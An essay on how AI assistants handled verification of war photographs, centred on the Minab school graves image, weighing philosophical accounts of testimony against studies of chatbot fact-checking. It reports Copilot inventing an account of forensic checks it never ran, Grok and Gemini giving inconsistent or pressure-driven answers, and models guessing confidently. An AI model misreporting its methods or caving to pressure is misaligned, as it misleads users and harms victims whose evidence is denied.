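On 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, US strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. On 2 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of small graves in neat rows and wrote that they were for the girls. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how Iranian opposition accounts abroad immediately labelled the picture AI-generated. In India, a lawyer said on X that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic, in a post viewed more than 600,000 times.

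Assistants supplied more wrong answers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, which rests on the Guardian's *A photo of Iran's bombed schoolgirl graveyard went viral* (2026), records that Gemini and Grok attributed the photograph to disasters in Turkey or Indonesia. Gemini chose Turkey, and changed its answer each time the Guardian objected. Grok told users that the graves were in Jakarta but gave other users a different explanation, according to ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026). (ASL19 is the organisation behind Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service.)

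Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, used a reverse image search, which looks for copies of the same picture, to trace the photograph to Araghchi's post. Reuters had published it on 2 March with a caption naming Minab, but credited it to Iran's Foreign Media Department and the West Asian News Agency, so the caption did not mean that a Reuters photographer had seen the graves. Alt News also matched another picture of the burial site, posted by Iran's embassy in India, to the view of Minab's cemetery on Google Maps. This match establishes the place but not the date. The reverse image search helps with the date because it found no copies from before the week of the funerals. In Democracy Now!'s *Who Bombed Girls' School in Iran?*, the investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy said that the BBC and *The New York Times* had also verified the aerial imagery as current.

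People had some reason to be suspicious of pictures from the Iranian government. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* reports that Iran's embassy in Austria published an image of a blood-spattered schoolbag that same week, and that a SynthID check showed it was made with Google's AI. A viewer who judged Araghchi's photograph only by who had posted it might well have rejected it. But anyone could check the cemetery's layout on the map without having to trust the minister.

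### How an assistant reaches an answer

An assistant can handle a question about a picture in several ways, sometimes combining them in one reply.

- It can answer from its training, because the picture resembles others that the model learned from.
- It can describe the picture in words and search the web for pages that fit the description.
- It can call a tool, such as a reverse image search or the SynthID detector.
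- It can produce a plausible answer without having found anything about this particular picture.

In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten genuine photographs by professional photojournalists. It asked whether each was real, and for its place, date and source. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that only 14 of 280 answers got the place, date and photographer all right. GPT-5, the best of the seven, did so just over a quarter of the time. Every chatbot labelled at least one photograph AI-generated, and one labelled six that way. The test included no fakes, so it cannot show how many fakes the chatbots would have caught. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are out of date, but the researchers also examined how the answers went wrong.

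Most of the chatbots began by describing the picture in words, whereas a reverse image search reduces its colours, shapes and textures to a kind of fingerprint and looks for the same fingerprint elsewhere. A verbal description can fit many pictures. One ChatGPT model mistook a kitchen in Morocco wrecked by the 2023 earthquake for one in Ukraine after shelling, since "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both. Similarly, "rows of freshly dug graves, seen from above" would fit Minab, an Indonesian cemetery during the pandemic, or a Turkish one after an earthquake. This may be why Gemini and Grok named different countries, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

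Chatbots can identify a photograph by reasoning from its details. Given an image of a flooded street in Valencia, Perplexity picked out a Spanish-looking number plate, southern European façades and the brown water, searched on those clues and eventually found the right photographer. This was its only success in ten attempts. Grok picked out many of the same details but gave most weight to a passer-by's "Venice Beach" shirt and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

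Microsoft's Copilot gave the worst answer. When asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, it said it had read the camera data, run reverse searches on three services and consulted US Copyright Office records. The file was a screenshot with no camera data. Copilot concluded that a man called John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Its report resembled the false heatmaps from Tehran, though nobody had intended this one to deceive.

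A reply based on a real search and a reply based on nothing can look the same to a user. Asking the assistant how it works does not reliably show which kind it gave. When RTÉ asked Grok this for *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, Grok replied that it relied on pattern recognition, cross-references and spotting artefacts, "not forensic lab tools". That may be accurate, but the description came from the same process that produced "Jakarta". Jared Mumm had the same problem when he asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays.

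A citation is more useful, because the user can follow it. Tal Hagin, an open-source intelligence analyst who spoke to PolitiFact, advises people always to check a chatbot's sources and never to rely on its summary alone. The largest study of the matter, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), supports this advice. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and serious problems with sourcing, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. Readers can't tell a bad link from a good one without opening it. If Grok had linked "Jakarta" to a photograph of a Jakarta cemetery, a reader could have compared the two pictures and seen that they differed. The Reuters Institute's survey suggests that most people who get news from chatbots do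 not regularly follow the links.

### When Grok was right about Minab

Grok also gave correct answers about the attack. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok mentioned Factnameh in three replies on 27 February, 147 on the day of the strike and 214 the day after. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total had reached 560 replies in 17 languages. Factnameh had begun checking pictures of the school within hours of the strike and had traced key footage to the site in Minab. Grok repeated those findings to people who had read elsewhere that the footage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan.

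ASL19 looked only at replies that named its own fact-checkers, so its count doesn't measure how often Grok was right overall. It does help with the generality problem. Asking Grok was a poor way to learn about Minab, but asking Grok and getting a link to a fact check that covers this picture was probably a much better one, because journalists had compared the footage with satellite images. Users can find out which process they are relying on only by opening the link.

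The better process also works only if a fact check exists and the assistant can reach it. In a survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI services, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. In the first hours after an attack, when people most want an answer, there may be no fact check to retrieve.

Chatbots can help work out where a photograph was taken without relying on an existing fact check. In the Tow Center's test, most of them found the exact location of a photograph of a Los Angeles protest by reading blurred signs in the background. The investigative group Bellingcat found that several ChatGPT models were better than Google Lens at locating pictures. The models sometimes notice vegetation or building styles that Bellingcat researcher Foeke Postma would have missed, he told the Columbia Journalism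 Review, but he can check their suggestions before believing them.

### Speaker, instrument or a third kind

How a user ought to treat the answer "Jakarta" depends partly on what sort of thing it is, and philosophers disagree about that.

The traditional view is that only people can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that this view rests on three assumptions: chatbots have no intentions, they are not subject to norms as people are, and nobody can trust them in the full sense in which people trust one another. Elizabeth Fricker takes the same view of recorded announcements at railway stations, which she calls fake testimony.

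In August 2025, users asked Grok about an AFP photograph of a severely malnourished girl in Gaza, and it told them the picture showed a child in Yemen in 2018. When people challenged this, Grok replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources". The next day it gave the same wrong answer. A journalist who wrote that sentence would be staking her reputation on it, but Grok's statement had no comparable backing. A French politician who had shared the genuine photograph faced public accusations of spreading disinformation.

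If the traditional view is right, any default permission to believe what people say does not extend to Gemini or Grok. Someone checking the Minab photograph would have to find a person willing to take responsibility for a claim about it. Alt News did so when it said the photograph was from Minab and showed its evidence. The claim that it was from Indonesia was backed by the Indian lawyer, whose claims Alt News had already corrected several times.

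Others would treat the answer as an instrument reading. Ernest Sosa requires that the instrument be reliable in the situation and that the user have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as a run of good results or other people's word. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) argues that stability is a better requirement than reliability. An instrument is stable if its output varies with the facts in a constant way, so that a user who understands the pattern can work back to the truth. For example, a clock that is always ten minutes fast gives false readings, but anyone who knows about the ten minutes can tell the time by it. Nobody could do this with a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

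In March 2026, Grok gave different accounts of the same graves at the Minab cemetery. ASL19 describes a similar inconsistency with an AI-made video of missiles falling like rain. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and supplied a date when asked in English, but connected it with Gaza when asked in Arabic. In the Tow Center's test, chatbots sometimes labelled a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph real, or the reverse. The answers varied with things that have no bearing on whether a picture is genuine, such as the language of the question and the format of the file.

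Asking again in a new chat or in another language can expose this kind of instability, but matching answers may only repeat a systematic error, as with Gemini's watermark reports. After Israeli strikes on Tehran, Grok identified a genuine video of fire running along the city's drainage channels as a Californian wildfire from 2017. It kept to this answer when users posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison, and even when X's head of product told it to revise its understanding. Gemini, by contrast, changed its account of the cemetery at every objection. A chatbot's reaction to objections helps users judge its answer only if it changes the answer when they produce evidence and keeps it when they merely complain.

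Freiman proposes a third kind, which he calls AI-testimony. An output counts as AI-testimony if it states a proposition, no other human is directly involved in producing and delivering it, and it seems to the recipient much like something a person would say. Gemini's wrong answer, "Turkey", meets all three conditions, but so would the correct one. The proposal is limited because its conditions identify AI-testimony but not which of it deserves belief. Iizuka made a similar criticism of an earlier version, which didn't specify when beliefs based on such outputs are justified.

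Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that coining new concepts does little to answer the questions people have about AI. He prefers to reason about a chatbot as if it were a human witness, while keeping track of where the comparison fails. This approach is helpful for the Minab photograph. If a stranger glanced at it and said "Jakarta", most people would ask how he knew, whether he had ever been to Minab or Jakarta, and whether he had looked it up or was going by memory. They would ask an assistant the same things, but the comparison fails in two ways. An assistant may invent an account of its own methods, as Copilot did, and language models tend to flatter or agree with whoever is questioning them. So the user has to look for the answers elsewhere, in a link that opens or in a published test of the tool.

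Iizuka's own solution is to classify a belief by what the user does with the output. Someone who reads "Jakarta" and believes that the graves are in Jakarta takes it at face value and is treating the assistant as a testifier. Whether that works depends on how often the assistant is right and how well the user can screen out its errors. Iizuka gives a simple model. Let *a* be the chance that an answer is true, and *b* the chance that the user judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Then

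chance that a belief is true = ab ÷ [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If an assistant is right 60% of the time and a user judges its answers correctly 90% of the time (*b* = 90%), 93% of the answers the user accepts are true, so a good judge can benefit from a mediocre source. If the user can only guess (*b* = 50%), that share falls to 60%. If the false answers are more appealing, *b* may drop below 50%. At 40%, only half of the answers the user accepts are true, and they would have done better to believe everything the assistant told them. Few readers in London or Delhi could tell a cemetery in Minab from one in Jakarta by looking, and many had a political reason to prefer one answer.

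Users who do not take the output at face value are treating the assistant as an instrument, the approach Iizuka finds most promising. Because millions of people use the same chatbot, they can probe it and share what they learn about its quirks, which would be rude and impractical with a human witness. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, gave ASL19 similar advice. He recommends narrow requests, such as to read any visible text or to list what is too blurred to identify, and warns against asking "Is this real?", which pushes the model to guess beyond the image. Even a wrong answer can serve as a lead. Someone who took "Jakarta" as a suggestion could look up aerial pictures of Jakarta's cemeteries and find that none matched. That comparison would justify ruling out Jakarta, however Grok's answer is classified.

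### Whether assistants show that they are guessing

Unreliable answers would do less harm if assistants said when they had no basis for an answer. According to research by OpenAI that RTÉ cites, training discourages this because it rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

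Studies from 2025 found that chatbots often guessed. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) examined Grok's answers to questions on X about the Israel-Iran war of that June. The study covered more than 100,000 posts from the war's first three days, according to Michigan Public (2025). DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a man who posted an AI-made video of a wrecked airport, insisted that it was real and invited people to ask Grok. When he asked Grok himself, it called the video "likely fabricated". Others then tagged Grok 353 times under the post, and it replied 312 times. Across the study, Grok's answers were more consistent when it drew on Community Notes, the corrections that X users write for each other, but it still contradicted itself. Euronews (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that Grok had trouble even with facts that others had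 already confirmed.

NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots on false claims from the news of June 2025. Of 330 answers, 198 refuted the claim, 94 contained false information and 38 were non-responses. When the chatbots did not refute a claim, they gave false information 71% of the time (94 of 132).

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a similar ratio for current models: of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share it guesses at. Its figures come from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The two right-hand columns of the table, calculated from these figures, give the share of a model's actual answers that would be right if it answered 60% or 20% of all questions correctly.

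| Model | Guesses when it lacks the right answer | Answers that are right, at 60% correct | Answers that are right, at 20% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 72% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 93% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 97% | 86% |

The difference between models matters most on hard questions, such as those about a new photograph from a war zone. An answer from a model that guesses freely is probably wrong on these questions, while an answer from one that usually abstains still deserves some confidence. But the firm's test used factual questions, not photographs, and a model that abstains when it lacks a date may still name a city when shown a photograph of a cemetery. The figures are a reason to test an assistant on pictures of known origin and see how often it declines to answer.

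Judging a chatbot by its tone is a poor substitute for such a trial. In the Tow Center's test, chatbots stated wrong answers confidently and hedged right ones with "likely" or "appears to be". They declined to answer less often in modes that search or reason for longer, but were not necessarily more accurate.

The evidence on photograph checks in late 2026 is mixed and comes mostly from single cases. In September someone circulated an altered picture of Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly identified it as authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Copilot cited insufficient evidence. Copilot had invented an entire forensic report a year earlier, so this looks like progress, though one answer cannot establish that. The same month, Novak (2026), in *Never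 Forget, AI Slop Is Polluting 9/11 History on the Internet*, found that chatbots kept describing an AI-made picture of Welles Crowther, who died rescuing people from the World Trade Center, as authentic. In a trial by the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026), Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake image of a funeral for Iranian children as real, the opposite of the mistake about Minab.

### A proposed standard for generative AI

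In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (August 2026), the Oxford computer scientists Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt set out what a generative AI system must offer before people are justified in relying on what it tells them. They start from the idea that a trustworthy informant is both competent and responsive to the people who depend on it. They assume the system is accurate and add three conditions, each of which it must meet however well it does on the others.

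Epistemic humility means showing the limits of an answer when the user is deciding whether to rely on it. A general disclaimer is not enough. The system should also explain what to do about those limits, and keep doing so when the user asks for confirmation or objects. Epistemic access means that users can inspect what supports a claim, see why the system chose those sources, and challenge the result. Resistance to epistemic injustice means taking seriously the knowledge and experience of users and affected communities.

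Gemini and Grok were wrong about the cemetery, so they failed before any of the three conditions applied. Meeting the humility condition would still have protected the people who consulted them, because an assistant that admitted it could not identify the place and suggested a reverse image search would have misled nobody. That condition also covers whole conversations, and Gemini violated this part by changing its answer under pressure without expressing more doubt each time.

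Access would have helped readers willing to use it. Grok's replies that named Factnameh came close to meeting this condition, because a reader could look up the fact check and see whether it dealt with the same footage. The exchange about the fires in Tehran failed it badly. Users contested the answer with comparison footage and a Community Note, but this made no difference. A reply box lets people object, but Karnatak and colleagues want an objection to be able to correct the output.

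It is less clear whether the third condition belongs in an account of warranted reliance. People in Minab knew what had happened at their school, while assistants were telling users that the cemetery in the photograph was in another country. Alimardani and Rigot point out that the victims then had to prove that their grief was real. This wronged them, and it also made the answers less accurate, because local knowledge was among the best evidence available. But if an assistant had correctly named Minab, shown the map and admitted what it could not establish, while treating the families' accounts dismissively, readers would have had good reason to believe it about the location and to object to how it treated the families. Requiring all three conditions seems too strict for a question as narrow as where a photograph was taken, though it may be right for the medical, legal and hiring decisions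 that Karnatak and colleagues mainly have in mind.

Access may not always be necessary either. A parent can rely on a thermometer without inspecting or contesting its reading, because other people have tested thermometers. If somebody tested an assistant on thousands of new news photographs and found a very low error rate, a user who knew this would have good reason to believe its next answer even without a link. Until then, users need links and admissions of doubt to judge whether to believe an answer. For the Minab photograph, the assistant could have said that the picture shows rows of new graves from above, that it could not tell where they were, and that the picture should be compared with the satellite view of Minab's cemetery. That would have been sufficient.

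## Asking Grok and Perplexity on X

On X, people who doubt a post can reply to it, tag Grok or Perplexity (an assistant built around web search) and ask whether it is true. The assistant answers publicly beneath the question. Users can also tag both. If the two assistants disagree, the user faces the problem that Hardwig set aside, of how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. If they agree, the user still has to decide how much more to believe them than one assistant alone.

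Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with them, and most concerned politics, economics or current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Both assistants were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate, as professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people had done in earlier research.

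Some people tag Grok only to mock whoever wrote the post. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and classified them with a language model, which labeled about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question. Many other users do seem to want an answer.

### What agreement with fact-checkers can show

Renault and colleagues compared Grok and Perplexity on posts that both had rated, and found that their ratings matched 52.6% of the time. On 13.6% of the posts, one assistant rated the post true and the other rated it false. On the remaining third, they differed less sharply. Human fact-checkers then rated a sample of 100 posts.

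| Who rated the posts | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
| Grok and the fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and the fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| The fact-checkers among themselves | 64.0% |

The 54.5% figure measures Grok's agreement with fact-checkers, which can differ from its accuracy. When Grok and a fact-checker disagree, the fact-checker may be wrong, or the post may be vague enough to support either rating. The fact-checkers disagreed with each other in more than a third of comparisons, so their ratings are a rough standard.

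A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose every post is either true or false, and each fact-checker is right with probability *p* and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.64

which gives a *p* of about 0.76. An assistant that never made a mistake would match a given fact-checker on only 76% of posts, because it would differ from the fact-checker on the other 24%. The real ratings allowed for answers between true and false, and fact-checkers may share mistakes, so 76% is only an illustration. Agreement with the professionals still has a ceiling well below 100%, and nobody knows exactly where it lies.

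Both assistants agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The assistants were therefore probably less useful than a second fact-checker would have been, at least on these posts.

### A track record belongs to a version

Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok through its API, which lets programmers use a model directly. These versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The gap could be due to a different model, different instructions, the material the bot finds on X, or the need to fit an answer into a short reply.

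Whatever the cause, people who tag Grok on X get an answer from the bot, and the API's better record gives them little reason to believe it. Similarly, Google's tests of SynthID could not show whether Gemini reported SynthID's results accurately. The same study made it defensible to say that Grok is as good as a fact-checker or that it is worse, depending on whether "Grok" meant the API or the bot.

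The results also keep changing. Wack and Warren cite a September 2026 revision of the study, in which three hired professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap has narrowed to 1.4 percentage points, partly because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less often than in the first sample.

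A chatbot's settings can also affect how it responds to conspiracy theories. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) tested several chatbots on such theories, including an older Grok model with a "Fun Mode". Perplexity was among the most consistent in countering them, while Grok's ordinary mode tended to present both sides. In Fun Mode, Grok did so even more consistently, and it also very often played down the seriousness of conspiracist views and joked about them.

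A model's accuracy also depends on the evidence it is given. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. Each model had to predict which of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checkers had chosen. The models did poorly until the researchers gave them selected evidence. The wording of a question can matter too. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, many of the six commercial chatbots tested in February 2026 correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news, but they did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise, as questions about doubtful posts often do.

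### Choosing between two experts

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and cannot judge the question himself. A default permission to believe what people say does not help, since the novice cannot believe both. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence he might use instead:

- the arguments that each expert gives;
- how many other experts agree with each;
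- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including any credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman calls much of an expert's argument esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and can take this as a sign that the first expert knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

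An assistant's speed and polish are almost no evidence that its answer is right. Wack and Warren found that Grok replied after a median of 59 seconds, and the software can write a wrong answer as fluently as a correct one. A named or linked source gives the user something to check, but only 30.4% of Grok's answers included one. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence. A user choosing between two contradictory answers could reasonably favour one with a relevant source over one that mentions only "reports".

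Chatbots have no degrees or professional licences, so the nearest thing to a credential is an outside audit. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots, including Grok and Perplexity, on ten false claims circulating in January 2026 and found that they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. That average is a reason for caution about all 11, but it can't be used to choose between two of them. Renault and colleagues compared Grok and Perplexity on 100 posts and found them about three points apart, too close to justify much of a preference. Elon Musk's March 2026 recommendation of Grok for fact-checking, reported by RTÉ, is not independent, because he owns the product.

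Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices who cannot judge an expert's present answer can still check some earlier ones, because an answer that once took expertise to judge can later become easy to verify. Few people in 2001 could work out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check by looking up. If a forecaster repeatedly gets such predictions right, laypeople can recognise the forecaster's ability without having it themselves.

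Claims about breaking news can often be checked in the same way, and much sooner. A user could save what Grok and Perplexity said about twenty uncertain posts, wait a fortnight and count how many answers were right. Few users seem to ask often enough to do this. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 and found that 76.8% of the users had asked it only once. The true share must be lower, since a sample misses some of each person's other questions. But many people evidently consulted Grok without ever having followed up its earlier answers.

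Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use Goldman's five criteria to escape their ignorance. He agrees that the criteria pick out better experts, but argues that applying them to a real dispute takes expertise, so in practice people extend their existing trust to new sources. If they trusted the wrong people to begin with, the criteria will lead them further wrong. The same objection applies to audits of chatbots, because a reader who thinks fact-checkers are biased will not trust Grok more for agreeing with them.

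The objection is weaker when users keep their own record of the assistants' accuracy. Someone who asks both assistants about events in her own town, or about a football match she attended, can check the answers without an expert. But their accuracy on such questions may not predict their accuracy on questions about a missile strike.

### Who owns the assistant, and who trusts it

Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should prefer an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does. An expert's interests can distort their conclusions even if they don't lie. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

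An owner's politics is a poor guide to how a model will answer. Musk controls both X and xAI, the company that makes Grok, and actively supports Republican causes, but evidence from 2025 suggests that Grok does not favour Republicans. *AI's Political Architecture* describes research in which Americans judged how models answered contentious political questions and rated Grok the most left-wing. When Grok rated posts on X, it found more inaccuracy on the Republican side, as did Perplexity and earlier human checks.

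Ownership could still matter on narrower questions, such as whether a damaging story about one of Musk's companies is true, but neither study tested this. X also profits from posts that attract attention, including some that Grok has to judge. It pays users according to the views, likes and shares they receive, and critics told RTÉ that this had encouraged fake war footage.

Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious than one expert's private interest, because a novice who consults more experts in that field will meet the same bias. In the research on political answers, even Democrats thought almost all the models leaned left. If they were right, a user who suspected Grok of leaning left would not escape that bias by asking Perplexity.

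Many users seem to choose an assistant by its political associations. In a preregistered survey experiment, Renault and colleagues showed fact checks by Grok and Perplexity to 1,592 Americans. The fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks had in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a fact check when they knew it came from Grok, which did not happen when Perplexity was named.

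A brand can be a legitimate reason for trust when people know its record. Grok and Perplexity had nearly the same record, so it could not justify believing one and doubting the other along party lines. People who accept Grok's verdicts because of what it stands for are trusting it blindly, since they would probably keep accepting them if an update made the bot worse. People who reject its verdicts because Musk owns it make a similar mistake and may dismiss correct answers.

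### What a second opinion is worth

The most obvious evidence on Goldman's list is how many other experts agree, and users on X can easily tag a second assistant. Suppose a post is equally likely to be true or false, and two assistants are each right 80% of the time. Even odds are realistic, since Wack and Warren found that Grok rated 51.4% of posts true among those on which it gave a clear verdict in early 2026. This suggests that people on X doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones.

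If the first assistant answers "true", the odds that the post is true rise from 1:1 to 4:1, an 80% chance. If the second makes its mistakes independently and also answers "true", the odds rise to 16:1, a 94% chance. But if the second copies the first, the chance stays at 80%. Real pairs of assistants will usually fall between these two cases.

| Second assistant | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that a shared verdict is right |
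|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Shares many of the first one's errors | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Copies the first | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The second assistant is right 80% of the time in every row, so a user who knows only each product's accuracy cannot tell which row applies. The middle row's figures are invented, but they show how quickly shared errors reduce the value of asking twice. When two equally accurate assistants contradict each other, each is equally likely to be right, and the user needs other evidence.

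Goldman gives the general rule. Let H be the claim that the post is true, X the first source and Y the second. When both assert H, the odds are multiplied by

[P(X asserts H | H) ÷ P(X asserts H | not H)] × [P(Y agrees | X asserts H, H) ÷ P(Y agrees | X asserts H, not H)]

The first bracket is the value of X's word. The second is what Y adds, which depends on whether Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A guru's devoted follower agrees either way, so the second bracket is 1, and even ten thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's word. The bracket is still 1 if Y repeats only 80% of what X says, provided Y's selection doesn't depend on whether it is true. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people who all heard it in the same place is no better evidence than hearing it from one of them.

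In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is false in general. He argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. He also gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts.

This has some merit, because people often choose whom to follow, and their choice can be evidence that the person is reliable. Suppose a novice doesn't know whether a doctor is any good, then learns that thirty other doctors send their own families to her. Those doctors may simply accept whatever she says about a particular illness, but the fact that they chose her is a good reason to believe her. Goldman's calculation leaves this out if it treats the first source's reliability as already known.

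Coady also finds some truth in Goldman's principle, which he explains using information cascades, an idea from economics. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. For example, the first two diners choose the restaurant on the left. The third has heard that the one on the right is better, but assumes the others know something and follows them, as does everyone after. A long queue may therefore reflect the judgement of only two people.

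The two philosophers seem closer than this exchange suggests. Goldman allows that Y's opinion can count even if it comes partly through X, provided that Y weighed X's reasons and would have rejected bad ones. Both philosophers care whether the second source would sometimes have rejected a mistake. An assistant therefore adds something if it opens a fact check, compares it with the post and notices that it concerns a different video, but not if it only repeats the headline.

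ASL19 found that Grok had sometimes read Factnameh's work. When Grok's verdict on a video matches Factnameh's for that reason, the match is not a second confirmation. If Perplexity then cites the same page, the user has three verdicts based on one investigation. Asking Perplexity could reveal that Grok had misread the page, but not that Factnameh was wrong.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

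Products from rival companies may not err independently. Goldman rejects assuming independence without evidence even for human experts, because people in the same field often learn from the same third parties. Researchers have measured how much language models' errors overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if errors were random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

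Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or were similar in size or design. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies, which is worrying for anyone seeking a second opinion. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between them. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the overlap, but probably not all of it, because two good models would then give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

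Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a range of models on legal questions and found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes did not show which one to believe.

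These percentages come from exam questions and can't be assumed to hold for posts on X. Two wrong answers to a true-or-false question are always the same, so the relevant figure is how often the second assistant is wrong when the first is. Nobody has published that figure for Grok and Perplexity. There is reason to expect it to be high for breaking news, because both assistants search the same web and may find the same viral falsehood before anyone has corrected it.

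The overlap also affects researchers who use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks the errors they share as correct. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the posts that Grok had rated. Among the posts it could resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This is good evidence that Grok was not giving verdicts at random, but weaker evidence that the verdicts were right, because the two models may share errors.

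Checking an AI's answer against a different kind of source is more useful than asking a second AI. A reverse image search, a local newspaper's report or a phone call to someone on the scene can also mislead, but rarely because of a flaw in a language model.

### Community Notes and the people who write them

X already collected second opinions on posts through its Community Notes programme when Grok arrived. Volunteers write short notes on posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under a post only if people whose past ratings have differed find it helpful. This rule gives some protection against shared bias, because one political camp cannot get a note displayed by itself, however many members it has. It protects less well against errors that both camps accept.

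The programme seems to have lost participants after Grok joined X in March 2025. The news site Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project participation without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of contributors, new notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell significantly below that projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes. They suspect that people use AI assistants instead, but say their data do not show that Grok caused the drop.

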